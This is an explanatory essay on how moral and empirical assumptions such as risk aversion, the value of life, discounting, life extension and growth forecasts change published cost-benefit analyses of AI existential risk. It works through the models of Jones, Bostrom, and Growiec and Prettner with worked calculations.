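# How Moral and Empirical Assumptions Change Cost-Benefit Analyses of AI Risk

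## What a cost-benefit analysis of AI risk calculates

A cost-benefit analysis of AI risk weighs the benefits of advanced AI against the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Governments use the same method to judge road-safety rules and pollution limits. One common result is a risk cutoff, the highest probability of catastrophe at which going ahead with AI is still better than doing without it. The economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, calculated a cutoff of about 2% under one ordinary set of assumptions, while the philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculated 97%. Both used the same formula, so the difference comes entirely from their inputs.

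Cost-benefit analysis was applied to other catastrophic risks before it was applied to AI. In 2004 the American judge Richard Posner published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*, which used it to assess asteroids, particle-accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism. According to Parson's review of the book, *The Big One* (2007), Posner set superintelligent machines aside because they were still decades of scientific work away. Martin and Pindyck's *Averting Catastrophes* (2014) argued that simple cost-benefit analysis breaks down when a society faces several possible catastrophes at once. Jones later built on this line of work.

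Recalculating with different inputs, which economists call sensitivity analysis, shows how heavily Posner's answers depended on his assumptions. He valued the loss from extinction at $600 trillion by counting the six billion people then alive, plus an arbitrary six billion future people, at $50,000 each. Another reviewer, Wiener (2005), pointed out that at the $7 million per life then used by US regulators, the living population alone would be valued at $42 quadrillion, seventy times as much. Posner also guessed that a particle collider had a one-in-ten-million chance per year of destroying the Earth. This gave an expected loss of $500 million, and the collider's costs exceeded its benefits by $100 million. When Parson substituted a published upper bound of one in 500 million, the expected loss fell to $10 million and the benefits exceeded the costs.

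### The working parts

An expected value is an average of possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A 1% chance of losing $1,000 is an expected loss of $10. The expected loss from a catastrophe is its probability multiplied by how bad it would be. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this formula "does not assign an agreed value to humanity's future", so whoever does the calculation has to supply that value.

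Someone also has to supply the catastrophe probability, p: the chance that advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe, over a stated period and for a stated policy. Without the period and the policy, two figures for p may not even concern the same event. Some authors work with a hazard rate instead, which is the chance of catastrophe per month or year given that none has happened yet. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives the conversion. A hazard of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, and the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. (It falls short of 12% because the catastrophe can happen only once.)

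To compare lives with money, analysts use the value of a statistical life. Suppose that 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to cut their own risk of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that economists get such figures either by asking people or by observing their choices, such as what they pay for smoke alarms and bike helmets or how much extra pay they want for dangerous work. The figure is a rate of exchange for small risks, not a measure of what a person would accept for certain death.

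Extra consumption is worth less to people who already have a lot. Risk aversion, γ, measures how fast its value falls as consumption rises. In the utility function that most of these papers use, the value of one more dollar is proportional to consumption raised to the power −γ. If consumption doubles, the next dollar is worth half as much when γ is 1, a quarter as much when γ is 2 and an eighth as much when γ is 3. The same idea applies to years of life. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip in which heads doubles their remaining lifespan and tails kills them immediately, even though the flip doesn't change the number of years they can expect to live.

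Discounting gives less value to costs and benefits the later they come. Shulman and Thornley value a particular reduction in catastrophic risk at $1.27 trillion if it came this year. If it came in ten years, a 7% discount rate would lower its value to $646 billion, which they calculate by dividing by 1.07 ten times. At 2%, a rate the US Environmental Protection Agency also uses, it would be worth about $1.04 trillion. In analyses of AI, the discount rate usually applies to welfare rather than money, so a happy year a century from now counts for less than a happy year today.

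The last tool is a population axiology, a theory of how to rank outcomes that contain different numbers of people or different people. In one possible future, ten billion people live well this century and nobody comes after them. In another, they are followed by ten billion more who live equally well in the next century. The total view adds up everyone's welfare, so it counts the longer future as twice as good. The average view ranks the two futures equally. A person-affecting view counts only effects on people who exist or will exist whatever is chosen, so the extra ten billion add nothing. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) represents the total and average views with a single exponent on population size, which is 1 for the total view and 0 for the average. Bostrom's paper adopts the person-affecting view and leaves for later work the impersonal view, which also counts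 people who may never exist.

### The formula

Call the value of a world with successful AI V₁ and the value of the world without it V₀. Count a catastrophe as zero. Going ahead then has an expected value of p × 0 + (1 − p) × V₁, and it beats doing without AI if

(1 − p) × V₁ > V₀

Divide both sides by V₁ and rearrange:

p < 1 − V₀/V₁

The right-hand side is the risk cutoff. Jones measures the two values in discounted welfare, and Bostrom uses years of life expectancy in his simplest model, but the algebra is the same. It also works for tiny risks. In a hypothetical example from the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog, switching on the Large Hadron Collider has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying mankind and otherwise improves every life. To justify the gamble, the improvement would need to be only about one part in a billion.

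Given a cutoff, the formula can be used to calculate how much the world without AI is worth relative to the world with successful AI. A cutoff of 2% means that the world without AI is worth 98% as much, and a cutoff of 97% means that it is worth 3% as much. The cutoff does not depend on how dangerous AI is, since p does not appear on the right-hand side of the formula. A person could accept the 97% cutoff and still oppose building AI because they believe that p is 99%.

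The cutoff assumes that a catastrophe has a value of zero. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero, which is a legitimate choice, but he must then add a constant to the utility function so that living is better than dying. An existential catastrophe might also leave something behind, such as survivors in a permanently bad state or AI systems whose own welfare matters. If it leaves an outcome worth D, we have to subtract D from both V₀ and V₁, and the cutoff becomes 1 − (V₀ − D)/(V₁ − D). If V₁ is 100 and V₀ is 60, the cutoff is 40% when D is zero, 50% when D is 20, and 33% when D is −20, which represents a catastrophe worse than leaving nothing behind. The formula also assumes that success is better than catastrophe, which someone who expects the long-term future to contain more suffering than happiness may deny.

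### Whether, when and how much

Published analyses use this framework to answer three different questions. One is whether to go ahead with AI at all, which depends on whether p is below the cutoff. If V₁ is still 100, V₀ is 60, D is zero and p is 30%, going ahead is worth 70 and doing without AI is worth 60. Going ahead is therefore better, as expected when p is below the cutoff of 40%.

Waiting may still be better than launching today. Suppose that a year's delay reduces the value of launching by a net 1%, because some people die in the meantime and the benefits arrive later. If a year of safety research lowers p to 28%, launching next year is worth 0.99 × 72, or 71.3, compared with 70 for launching today, so waiting is better. If the research lowers p only to 29.5%, launching next year is worth 69.8, so launching today is better. The break-even is a fall of about 0.7 percentage points.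 The best time to launch is when another year's delay would no longer reduce p enough to make up for the value lost. Finding that date requires knowing both how high p is and how it changes over time. This is why Bostrom finds that waiting months or a few years is best under many of his settings, even though he calculates that launching at once is better than never launching if p is below 97%. Gan studies a variant in which a regulator promises to cap both the monthly hazard and the length of the delay, and asks when the regulator can keep both promises.

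How much to spend on safety is a separate matter again. In the example, each percentage point off p adds 1 to the value of going ahead, so a programme that achieves it is worth anything up to 1. That upper limit is society's willingness to pay: the most it would give up to obtain a stated reduction in risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes it as given that AI will be developed and works out the best ratio of safety spending to consumption as a product of three numbers:

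effectiveness of spending × p × value of remaining life

Effectiveness here is an elasticity, the percentage by which p falls for each 1% increase in spending. Jones uses a cautious value of 0.01. He sets p at 1% and values an average American's remaining life at 180 times a year's consumption, or $10 million. Multiplying 0.01, 1% and 180 gives 0.018, so these figures could justify spending roughly 1.8% of GDP. Shulman and Thornley ask whether a particular set of measures is worth its cost. They describe measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States under $400 billion, compare that with the $646 billion benefit above, and conclude that the government should pay.

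Growiec and Prettner find that, under low risk aversion, a planner would accept very large extinction risks for the sake of AI-driven growth and would also pay remarkably large sums to reduce those risks. These results are consistent because the planner accepts such large risks only when the benefits of growth are also large, and large benefits are worth paying to protect.

### Where the inputs enter

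Every input in dispute acts on p, on one of the two values, or on the effect that a policy has on p.

| Input | Where it enters | Facts or values? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion (γ) | The ratio of V₀ to V₁ | Both |
| Size of AI's benefits, in growth or longer lives | V₁ | Facts |
| Catastrophe probability | p | Facts |
| Value of a statistical life | The exchange rate between welfare and money | Both |
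| Safety productivity: how much a month of safety research, or a dollar spent on it, lowers p | The effect of policy on p | Facts |
| Background risk: the yearly chance of death or existential catastrophe from causes other than advanced AI | V₀, V₁ and the cost of waiting | Facts |
| Discount rate | V₀ and V₁ | Mostly values |
| Moral weight of future people | V₀ and V₁ | Values |
| Sign of the future: whether the expected value of the long-term future is positive or negative | V₀ and V₁ | Both |
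| Welfare of digital minds: AI systems or other software whose own welfare would matter morally | V₁, and what a catastrophe leaves behind | Both |
| Fat tails: distributions whose extreme outcomes become improbable so slowly that they can dominate or destroy an average | The averages behind p, V₀ and V₁ | Both |

A moral assumption can be decisive for how much to spend on making AI safe without affecting whether to build it. The cutoff changes only when the ratio of V₀ to V₁ changes, so an input that multiplies both values equally has no effect on it. Jones shows that population size and the discount rate cancel in this way in the simpler of the two models in *The A.I. Dilemma*. The amount worth spending on safety does depend on the size of the values, because the cost is in today's dollars. If both values become ten times larger, for instance because the analysis counts ten times as many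 people, the cutoff stays at 40% but the willingness to pay for each percentage point of safety rises tenfold.

The right-hand column of the table separates inputs that evidence could settle from those it could not. An input is moral if two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about it, as they could about whether extinction wrongs or deprives people who would otherwise have been born. How much a month of safety research lowers the hazard is an empirical question, although Gan notes that nobody has measured it and that a regulator would have to write the rules before finding out.

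Several inputs mix moral and empirical assumptions. Economists estimate γ from individuals' choices, and Growiec and Prettner rely on those estimates when they prefer a γ above 1. But they warn that in their model γ, which describes how one person spreads consumption over time, also determines how much extinction risk humanity should accept, and it is not obvious that it should. Better data on household saving would not settle that question. The discount rate also mixes the two kinds of assumption. Shulman and Thornley report that US agencies justify their rates partly by opportunity cost, which is a fact about what else the money could earn, and partly by people's preference for having things sooner, which may or may not be a good reason to give less weight to the welfare of later generations.

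Moral assumptions can also be built into a model's structure, where varying its parameters won't reveal them. In Jones's model, "10% of the population dies" and "there is a 10% chance that everyone dies" are equally bad, because each person faces a 10% chance of death in both cases. Many people think the risk of extinction is worse, and Jones grants that building their view into the model could lower the cutoffs.

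## Risk aversion and the value of extra consumption

If AI made everyone ten times richer and welfare rose in proportion to consumption, the world with AI would be worth ten times as much as the world without it, and the highest extinction risk worth accepting would be 90%. Risk aversion (γ) lowers that cutoff, and few inputs matter more. In Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (published in 2024), raising γ from about 1 to 2 lowers the extinction risk worth accepting for faster growth from roughly one in three to one in twenty.

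### From consumption to welfare

Jones writes the welfare from a year of life with consumption c as

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

When γ is exactly 1, the second term becomes the natural logarithm of c. When γ is above 1, the second term is negative however rich people are, so Jones needs the constant ū to make living better than dying. The larger ū is, the more people lose by dying.

Jones sets it from what Americans pay for safety. A value of a statistical life of $10 million, for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, comes to $250,000 per year of life. Average consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption. In the model this ratio is

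v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = ū × c^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ)

where u′(c) is the welfare from one more dollar. (When γ is 1, v(c) is simply ū + log c.) If today's consumption counts as 1 and v is 6 today, ū has to be 6 when γ is 1, 7 when γ is 2 and 6.5 when γ is 3. The utility of a year of life then rises with consumption as follows.

| Consumption relative to today | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
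| 1 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 6.69 | 6.50 | 6.38 |
| 10 | 8.30 | 6.90 | 6.50 |
| 55 | 10.01 | 6.98 | 6.50 |
| Infinite | No limit | 7.00 | 6.50 |

When γ is 2, utility is 7 − 1/c. Doubling consumption closes half the gap to the upper limit of 7, and even infinite consumption would add only one unit to the six that people already have. Utility is bounded in this way whenever γ is above 1. When γ is 1, utility is unbounded, and each doubling of consumption adds 0.69, however rich people already are. When γ is below 1, utility is also unbounded and rises even faster.

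### How long to run a dangerous AI

In Jones's simpler model, society can run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. A social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who maximises expected welfare, chooses how long to run it. Jones assumes for simplicity that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that, if humanity survives, consumption then stays constant forever.

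One more year of AI adds 10% to consumption and puts every remaining year of life at a 1% risk. It is worth having as long as

yearly risk × v(c) < growth rate

At these rates, the planner should stop when v reaches 10. It is 6 today, so when to stop depends on how much richer people must become before a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

With γ of 1, log c has to rise by 4, which means that consumption has to grow 55-fold. For comparison, US income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. At 10% a year it takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. With γ of 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when people are only 57% richer. The planner runs the AI for 4.5 years at a total risk of 4%. With γ of 3 the answer is 2.4 years and 2%. (If the yearly risk were 2%, the planner would never switch the AI on at any of these values.)

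The same rule implies that poorer people would accept more risk than richer people. With γ of 2 and the 1% yearly extinction risk, a year of life is worth 2.5 times annual consumption to people with half of average US consumption. They would want to run the AI for about 11 years, accepting an 11% chance of extinction. For people with twice the average, a year of life is worth 13 times their annual consumption, and they would not want to run the AI at all. A planner who uses the US average therefore makes a choice that many poorer people would find too cautious.

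### A one-time risk, and infinite consumption

Jones's second model has a single choice between adopting AI, which carries a one-time extinction risk, and doing without it forever. Unlike in the first model, the economy grows at 2% a year even without AI. Future welfare is discounted at 2% a year, which is the sum of a 1% death rate and the rate of time preference net of births.

The calculation is short when γ is 2. Utility at the ceiling of 7, received forever, is worth 7/0.02 = 350. From this we subtract the shortfall, 1/c, which shrinks as people get richer. If consumption grows at rate g, the total discounted shortfall is 1/(0.02 + g), so

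V₀ = 350 − 1/0.04 = 325

V₁ = 350 − 1/0.12 = 341.7

The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. It falls to 1.9% when γ is 3 and rises to 35% when γ is 1.01, which Jones uses as a stand-in for logarithmic utility. All these figures assume that AI does nothing to lengthen lives. If it did, they would be considerably higher.

Now let AI bring a singularity, which in this model means infinite consumption at once. The shortfall disappears, V₁ is 350, and the cutoff is 25/350, or about 7%. Jones's general formula shows where the number comes from:

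cutoff = 1/(1 + (γ−1) × v) × 1/(1 + (γ−1) × g₀/r)

Growth without AI, g₀, and the effective discount rate, r, are both 2%. With γ of 2 and v of 6, the first factor is 1/7, because one of the seven units of utility at the ceiling comes from extra consumption. The second factor is 1/2, because ordinary growth would have closed half of the discounted gap to the ceiling anyway. The cutoff is the product of the two factors, 1/14, or about 7.1%. With γ of 3, the factors are 1/13 and 1/3, and the cutoff falls to 2.6%.

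When γ is 2, growth of 10% a year delivers two-thirds of what infinite consumption would add. Jones made a stronger claim in Stanford GSB Insights' *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise* (2024), saying that such growth "would be just as good as a singularity". He cautioned that his results are neither predictions nor prescriptions.

When γ is 1 or less, the singularity has infinite value, and the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics works with γ above 1. His reaction is reasonable, but it is a judgement about the conclusion, not independent evidence about γ. In the formula, the highest extinction risk the planner accepts for a singularity also falls steeply just above 1, from 93% at γ = 1.01 to 17% at γ = 1.5.

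### Whether the ceiling is fixed

The low cutoffs depend on a ceiling on welfare that technology doesn't change. The economist Philip Trammell argues in *New Products and Long Term Welfare* that technology probably does change it. He imagines a society whose only good is horses. Its economists would find that more horses add less and less welfare, and would infer a ceiling. Yet a middle-class American today seems better off than anyone could be with unlimited horses but no other goods, not even medicine. In Trammell's model, the ceiling is proportional to the range of goods that cannot easily replace one another, so a new kind of good raises it but a bigger loaf of bread does not.

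A small rise in the ceiling makes a large difference to Jones's result. If γ is 2 and an AI singularity lifted the ceiling from 7 to 8, V₁ would be 8/0.02 = 400 and the cutoff would rise from 7% to 19%. This overstates the effect, because it assumes the new goods arrive at once and would never have arrived without AI. But if AI invents new kinds of goods, rather than only producing more of the existing ones, the cutoff should be higher than Jones's table gives for the same γ. It is hard to say how much higher, because nobody can observe how much goods that don't exist yet would raise welfare.

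The value of additional people can also diminish, as the value of extra consumption does. Jones's planner treats twice as many people as twice as good. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, harsimony (2024) let AI raise population growth from 1% to 2% a year alongside a singularity, and the planner accepted a 52% risk of extinction. The accepted risk fell to 36% when the value of population rose only with its logarithm, and to 8% under a function with faster diminishing returns. The exact figures deserve little weight, because harsimony simplifies the logarithmic case by assuming that adding a constant to a utility function changes nothing, which isn't true once extinction has a fixed value of zero. The direction of the result is still sound, because a planner who values each additional person less than the last has less to gain from the gamble.

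### Why Growiec and Prettner's cutoffs are so much lower

In the 2026 version of *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner make a similar comparison and reach far more cautious answers. In their main case, AI raises annual growth from 1.75% to 30%, the discount rate is 3% and γ is 1.5. The planner should go ahead only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. Jones's formula gives a cutoff of about 10% for the same γ, even though he assumes slower growth with AI.

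Most of the gap comes from where the two papers put zero. Growiec and Prettner use

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1−γ)

and measure consumption as a multiple of a subsistence level, at which life has the same value as death. They do not fit a separate constant to what people pay for safety. Their published cutoffs imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence. For an American who consumes $40,000 a year, subsistence would be about 85 cents a year. People that far above zero have almost nothing left to gain: with γ of 2 they are already at 99.998% of the ceiling. A year of life is then worth 47,000 years' consumption, or nearly $2 billion, where Jones has six years' consumption.

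We can keep their growth rates, discount rate and curvature, and change only the constant so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption.

| γ | Growiec and Prettner's cutoff | Cutoff if a year of life is worth six years' consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any risk short of certainty | Any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

Higher γ still means more caution, but the fall from 59% to 8% is much smaller than the fall from 45% to a thousandth of a percent. The 0.28% figure is therefore poor evidence that ordinary risk aversion rules out all but the safest AI. It holds only if one also accepts a value of life far above what people's behaviour supports.

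(The top row has a different explanation. With γ of 0.7 and 30% growth, utility eventually grows by 9% a year while the planner discounts it at only 3%, so the total is infinite. If AI growth were 5%, the total would be finite and their cutoff would be 40%.)

The choice of zero also affects their results on delayed extinction. They calculate how long guaranteed extinction would have to be delayed for the planner to accept it in return for 30% growth in the meantime. It would have to come 42 years after AI takes over if γ is 1, and 196 years after if γ is 1.5. Valuing a year of life at six years' consumption lowers the second figure to about 63 years.

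### What the planner would pay

Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up every year, forever, to make successful AI certain. They do this only for γ = 1 and treat the result as a lower bound, because they say that at higher values the planner would either refuse to build the AI or give up almost all consumption to remove the risk.

In the main case, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Utility with successful AI averages 20.76 a year after discounting, with 10.76 coming from today's consumption and 10 from growth, so a 10% chance of losing it lowers expected utility by 2.08 a year. Because utility is logarithmic, a given percentage cut in consumption reduces welfare by the same amount at any level of wealth. Cutting consumption to a fraction x of its original level reduces utility by −log x,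 which equals 2.08 when x is 0.125.

Giving up seven-eighths of consumption is less extreme than it sounds when consumption grows by 30% a year, because it leaves people about seven years behind where they would otherwise have been. The early years would be hardest, since people would begin on an eighth of what they consume today. A model with one representative consumer understates this burden.

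Unlike the cutoffs, this result barely depends on the choice of zero. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption, the planner gives up 80% when γ is 1 and 91% when it is 1.5. The case for spending heavily on safety is therefore much more robust than the case for refusing a 1% risk, at least if the spending removes the danger.

### Evidence on γ

*People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2022), whose journal version is *Relative Risk Aversion* (2025), is the largest review of direct estimates. It covers 1,021 estimates from 92 studies that infer γ from how people's consumption moves with the returns on their assets, and that separate dislike of risk from dislike of uneven consumption over time. The average estimate was 7.5 in economics and 45 in finance. Much of this was due to publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to favour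 large and statistically significant results. After correcting for it, Elminejad and colleagues put the average at 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance.

They warn against reading a γ of 1 as support for logarithmic utility, and so for Jones's one-in-three gamble. Logarithmic utility also implies a particular willingness to shift consumption between years, and an earlier meta-analysis by Havranek found that people are only about a third as willing as it implies. In Jones's utility function, where γ governs both risk aversion and the willingness to shift consumption, that finding corresponds to a γ of about 3. Trammell describes the opposite pattern, in which people act as if γ were high when they choose between stocks and bonds and low when they decide how much to save. The two accounts may be compatible, since he draws on financial puzzles and estimates of γ from finance are higher.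 But then no single γ describes what people do, and the analyst has to decide which behaviour is relevant to extinction.

The amounts people pay for safety at different incomes provide another test of γ. In Jones's utility function, a 1% rise in consumption raises the money value of a year of life by about γ + 1/v percent. At today's American values, that is 1.2% if γ is 1 and 2.2% if γ is 2. *Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, a meta-analysis of surveys, estimates the rise at about 0.55% in richer countries and 1.0% in poorer ones. Both figures are below what logarithmic utility (γ of 1) predicts. Taken literally, they suggest that γ is below 1, in which case a planner would take enormous risks for growth.

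These results shouldn't be taken literally, because differences between countries at one time may not show how one society's values would change as it grew richer, and people answering a survey are not actually paying. Still, Jones's low cutoffs depend on the value of life rising quickly with income, and this evidence goes against that.

All of these studies also observe people at ordinary levels of consumption, but whether utility has a ceiling depends on what happens at levels nobody has experienced. Someone could have a γ of 1 across the range economists can observe and still run out of worthwhile things to buy at a thousand times today's income. The data provide some evidence about the value of a 57% gain in consumption but very little about that of a 55-fold gain, so the cutoffs for very rapid growth depend mostly on the chosen formula.

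### Gambles with money and gambles with humanity

Even a perfect estimate of γ would describe only how people treat risks to themselves. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, explain why a risk to everyone may be different. Reproduction partly insures a family against individual deaths, because a person who dies can leave descendants, but it offers no insurance against extinction.

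In the model, each person has a yearly chance m of dying alone and a yearly chance M of dying with everybody else. A purely selfish person discounts the future at roughly m + M and doesn't care which kind of death it is. Someone who values the whole family line discounts at m + M − b, where b is the birth rate. If births exactly replace individual deaths, this rate is just M. A population that loses a tenth of its members every year and replaces them is the same size after 50 years, while one that faces a 10% yearly chance of extinction has about a 0.5% chance of still existing.

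This is a strong reason to doubt that private gambles reveal how much extinction risk to accept, but it does not show that γ should be higher. γ describes what extra consumption is worth, and the objection concerns how bad extinction is. An analyst can represent the objection directly by giving extinction a value below zero. If extinction were twice as great a loss relative to the world without AI as Jones assumes, the cutoff in his model with 10% growth would fall from 4.9% to 2.5% with γ of 2, and from 35% to 21% with γ of 1.01. Doubling the badness of extinction therefore matters, but less than the choice between those two values of γ.

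Growiec and Prettner suggest another approach, which treats extra aversion to extinction as a higher discount rate. This doesn't work well for an immediate risk. In their results with γ = 2 and 30% growth, raising the discount rate from 3% to 5% makes the planner slightly more willing to gamble.

They also point out that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will probably make the decision, and that these people may be unusually tolerant of risk. They think calculations with γ of 1 or less partly reflect this tolerance. If so, those calculations help predict what the leaders will do, but they don't give anyone else a reason to accept the same odds.

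## Longer lives, faster growth and the cost of delay

The cutoffs for faster growth leave out longer lives, which matter far more than any growth rate to a planner with γ of 2 or more. In Jones's model of a one-time extinction risk, if successful AI brings only 10% growth, the cutoff is 4.9% when γ is 2 and 1.9% when γ is 3. If AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the cutoffs rise to 29.0% and 26.5%.

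Jones's discount rate for future welfare includes the death rate, so halving the death rate lowers the discount rate from 2% to 1.5%. With γ of 2, utility at the ceiling is now worth 7/0.015 = 466.7, and the shortfall is 1/0.115 = 8.7. Subtracting the shortfall gives a V₁ of 458. V₀ is still 325, so 1 − V₀/V₁ is 1 − 325/458, or 29%.

Faster growth contributes little to this. If AI halved the death rate and left growth at 2%, the cutoff would be 26% with γ of 2 and 25% with γ of 3. Halving the death rate lowers the discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, which makes a constant stream of welfare a third more valuable. That increase justifies a risk of up to 25% for any value of γ.

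The ceiling on utility limits how much extra consumption can improve each year of life, but longer lives add more years. With γ of 2, infinite consumption adds one unit to the value of a year, while an extra year of life adds six or seven. Jones describes lower mortality as being "in the same units" as extinction risk. A person's chance of surviving depends only on the sum of mortality and extinction risk, so a planner can trade one for the other without considering the utility of consumption.

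Jones uses the halving as an illustration. He argues that an AI able to produce 10% growth would surely also produce medical advances, and points to protein folding and drug discovery, but he doesn't estimate how large the advances would be. He also assumes that extra years of life don't lose value as they add up, so apart from discounting, a person's 150th year is worth as much as their 50th.

### Forty years against 1,400

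Bostrom's simplest model drops consumption altogether and counts only the remaining years of people now alive. Without superintelligence they have about 40 years left on average, which he gets by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy of 73. With it, he supposes that rejuvenation medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people live for another 1,400 years on average. Launching at once raises life expectancy if

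(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any p below 97%.

Commenters on the paper called the 1,400-year figure arbitrary. It is, but changing it hardly affects the cutoff, which is 90% for a life expectancy of 400 years and almost 100% for a million. The cutoff is sensitive to life expectancy only when the gain is small. In Bostrom's more modest case, AI adds just 20 years, perhaps because ageing itself proves incurable, and the cutoff is 1 − 40/60, or 33%. By this calculation, a one-in-three chance of killing everyone would still be acceptable in exchange for an average of 20 more years each.

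Bostrom then allows for life after AI being better as well as longer. He gives each year a quality weight, q₀ before AI and q₁ after, and the cutoff becomes

1 − (q₀ × 40)/(q₁ × 1,400)

If life becomes twice as good, the cutoff rises from 97% to 98.6%. In the 20-year case, it rises from 33% to 67%.

The effect of quality also levels off when waiting makes AI safer. If the discount rate is 3% and safety research cuts p by a tenth of its current value each year, Bostrom's formula favours launching immediately when p is below 15% for a life after AI no better than today's, 25% for one twice as good and 32% for one ten times as good. This threshold never passes 34%, however good life becomes. At a p of 50%, a year's research would raise the chance of success from 50% to 55%, a relative increase of a tenth, while deaths and discounting would reduce the value of success by about 5.5%. A better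 life after AI would increase the gain and the loss in the same proportion, so waiting would still be the better choice.

Doubling the quality of life is a big assumption. With γ = 2 in Jones's utility function, even infinite consumption makes a year of life only 17% better than an American's year today. With logarithmic utility, making a year twice as good takes a 400-fold rise in consumption. Anyone who uses a weight of 2 or 10 must therefore expect AI to improve life in ways that more consumption of today's goods cannot, such as through better health or the new kinds of goods that Trammell describes.

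### When extra years are worth less

If most people would refuse to stake their lives on a coin flip to double their remaining years, they value a life of 1,400 years at less than 35 times a life of 40. Bostrom represents this by raising total life-years, after discounting and adjusting for quality, to the power 1 − γ. This γ differs from the γ for consumption, and estimates of it are much lower. He takes 0.26 from health economics research, with a range of 0.15 to 0.35.

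A simplified calculation shows the effect on the go/no-go cutoff. It treats 40 and 1,400 years as certain lifespans and ignores discounting, so that

cutoff = 1 − (40/1,400)^(1−γ)

With γ of 0.26, the ratio raised to the power 0.74 is 0.07, and the cutoff is 93%. With γ of 0.8, the ratio raised to the power 0.2 is 0.49, and the cutoff is 51%. (Letting lifespans vary, with a constant yearly chance of death, shrinks both sides by the same factor and leaves these numbers unchanged.)

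| γ over life-years | Cutoff for 1,400 years | Cutoff for 20 extra years | Highest risk of death worth taking to double a lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 33% | 50% |
| 0.26 | 93% | 26% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 51% | 8% | 13% |

Readers can use the last column to check the estimates against their own preferences. A person with a γ of 0.26 would accept a 40% chance of dying today in return for a 60% chance of doubling their remaining years. Someone who finds that reckless has a γ above Bostrom's range. Health economists also study lives of ordinary length, so their estimates provide little evidence about the value of the years between ages 700 and 800.

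As γ approaches 1, the cutoff falls to zero, because logarithmic utility of life-years has no lower limit and having zero years left is therefore infinitely bad. A γ of 1 has almost the opposite effect when applied to consumption, where Jones's planner accepts any risk short of certainty for a singularity.

Bostrom also tried an exponential curve, which does cap the value of a long life. The resulting launch dates were broadly similar, but later where the potential benefit was largest.

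### How much faster the economy could grow

Published estimates of AI's effect on growth differ by a factor of several hundred. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) reports that the economist Daron Acemoglu multiplied the share of tasks that AI affects by the cost savings on each, and estimated a total productivity gain of 0.53% to 0.66% over a decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of his empirical choices and estimated a gain of 0.7 points a year. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts that the economy will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040.

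The explosive forecasts rely on a feedback loop. New ideas drive long-run growth, and people produce them slowly. If AI can do research, including research on better AI and better robots, then more ideas produce more researchers, who produce more ideas. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, accepts that this could push growth above 10% a year. But US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification and the arrival of computers, and Jones thinks "weak links" will slow any acceleration. (After finishing the article he took leave from Stanford to work for the AI company Anthropic.)

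A weak link is a task that other tasks cannot replace. In Jones's example, making an unlimited amount of some tasks' output multiplies total output by

1/(1 − s)

where s is those tasks' share of the economy. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so infinite free software would make the country only 2% richer. If the share is 50%, output doubles, and if it is 99%, output rises a hundredfold. Only at 100% does it become infinite.

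*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the last link will be human checking of what AI produces, and that even a remaining 1% of essential oversight would prevent a singularity. By Jones's formula, the economy could still grow a hundredfold. With γ of 2, that growth would deliver 99% of the welfare gain from infinite consumption. A planner with this γ would therefore care much more about how soon the other links disappear than about whether the last one ever does.

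*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) simulates how quickly automation could raise economic growth. If automation continues as it has since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes explode, but not until around 2060. The paper also estimates that 87% of American business productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 would have disappeared if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, which supports the idea that automation drives growth. The underlying measurement is shaky, though, because Jones and Tonetti identified which tasks had been automated by asking ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic".

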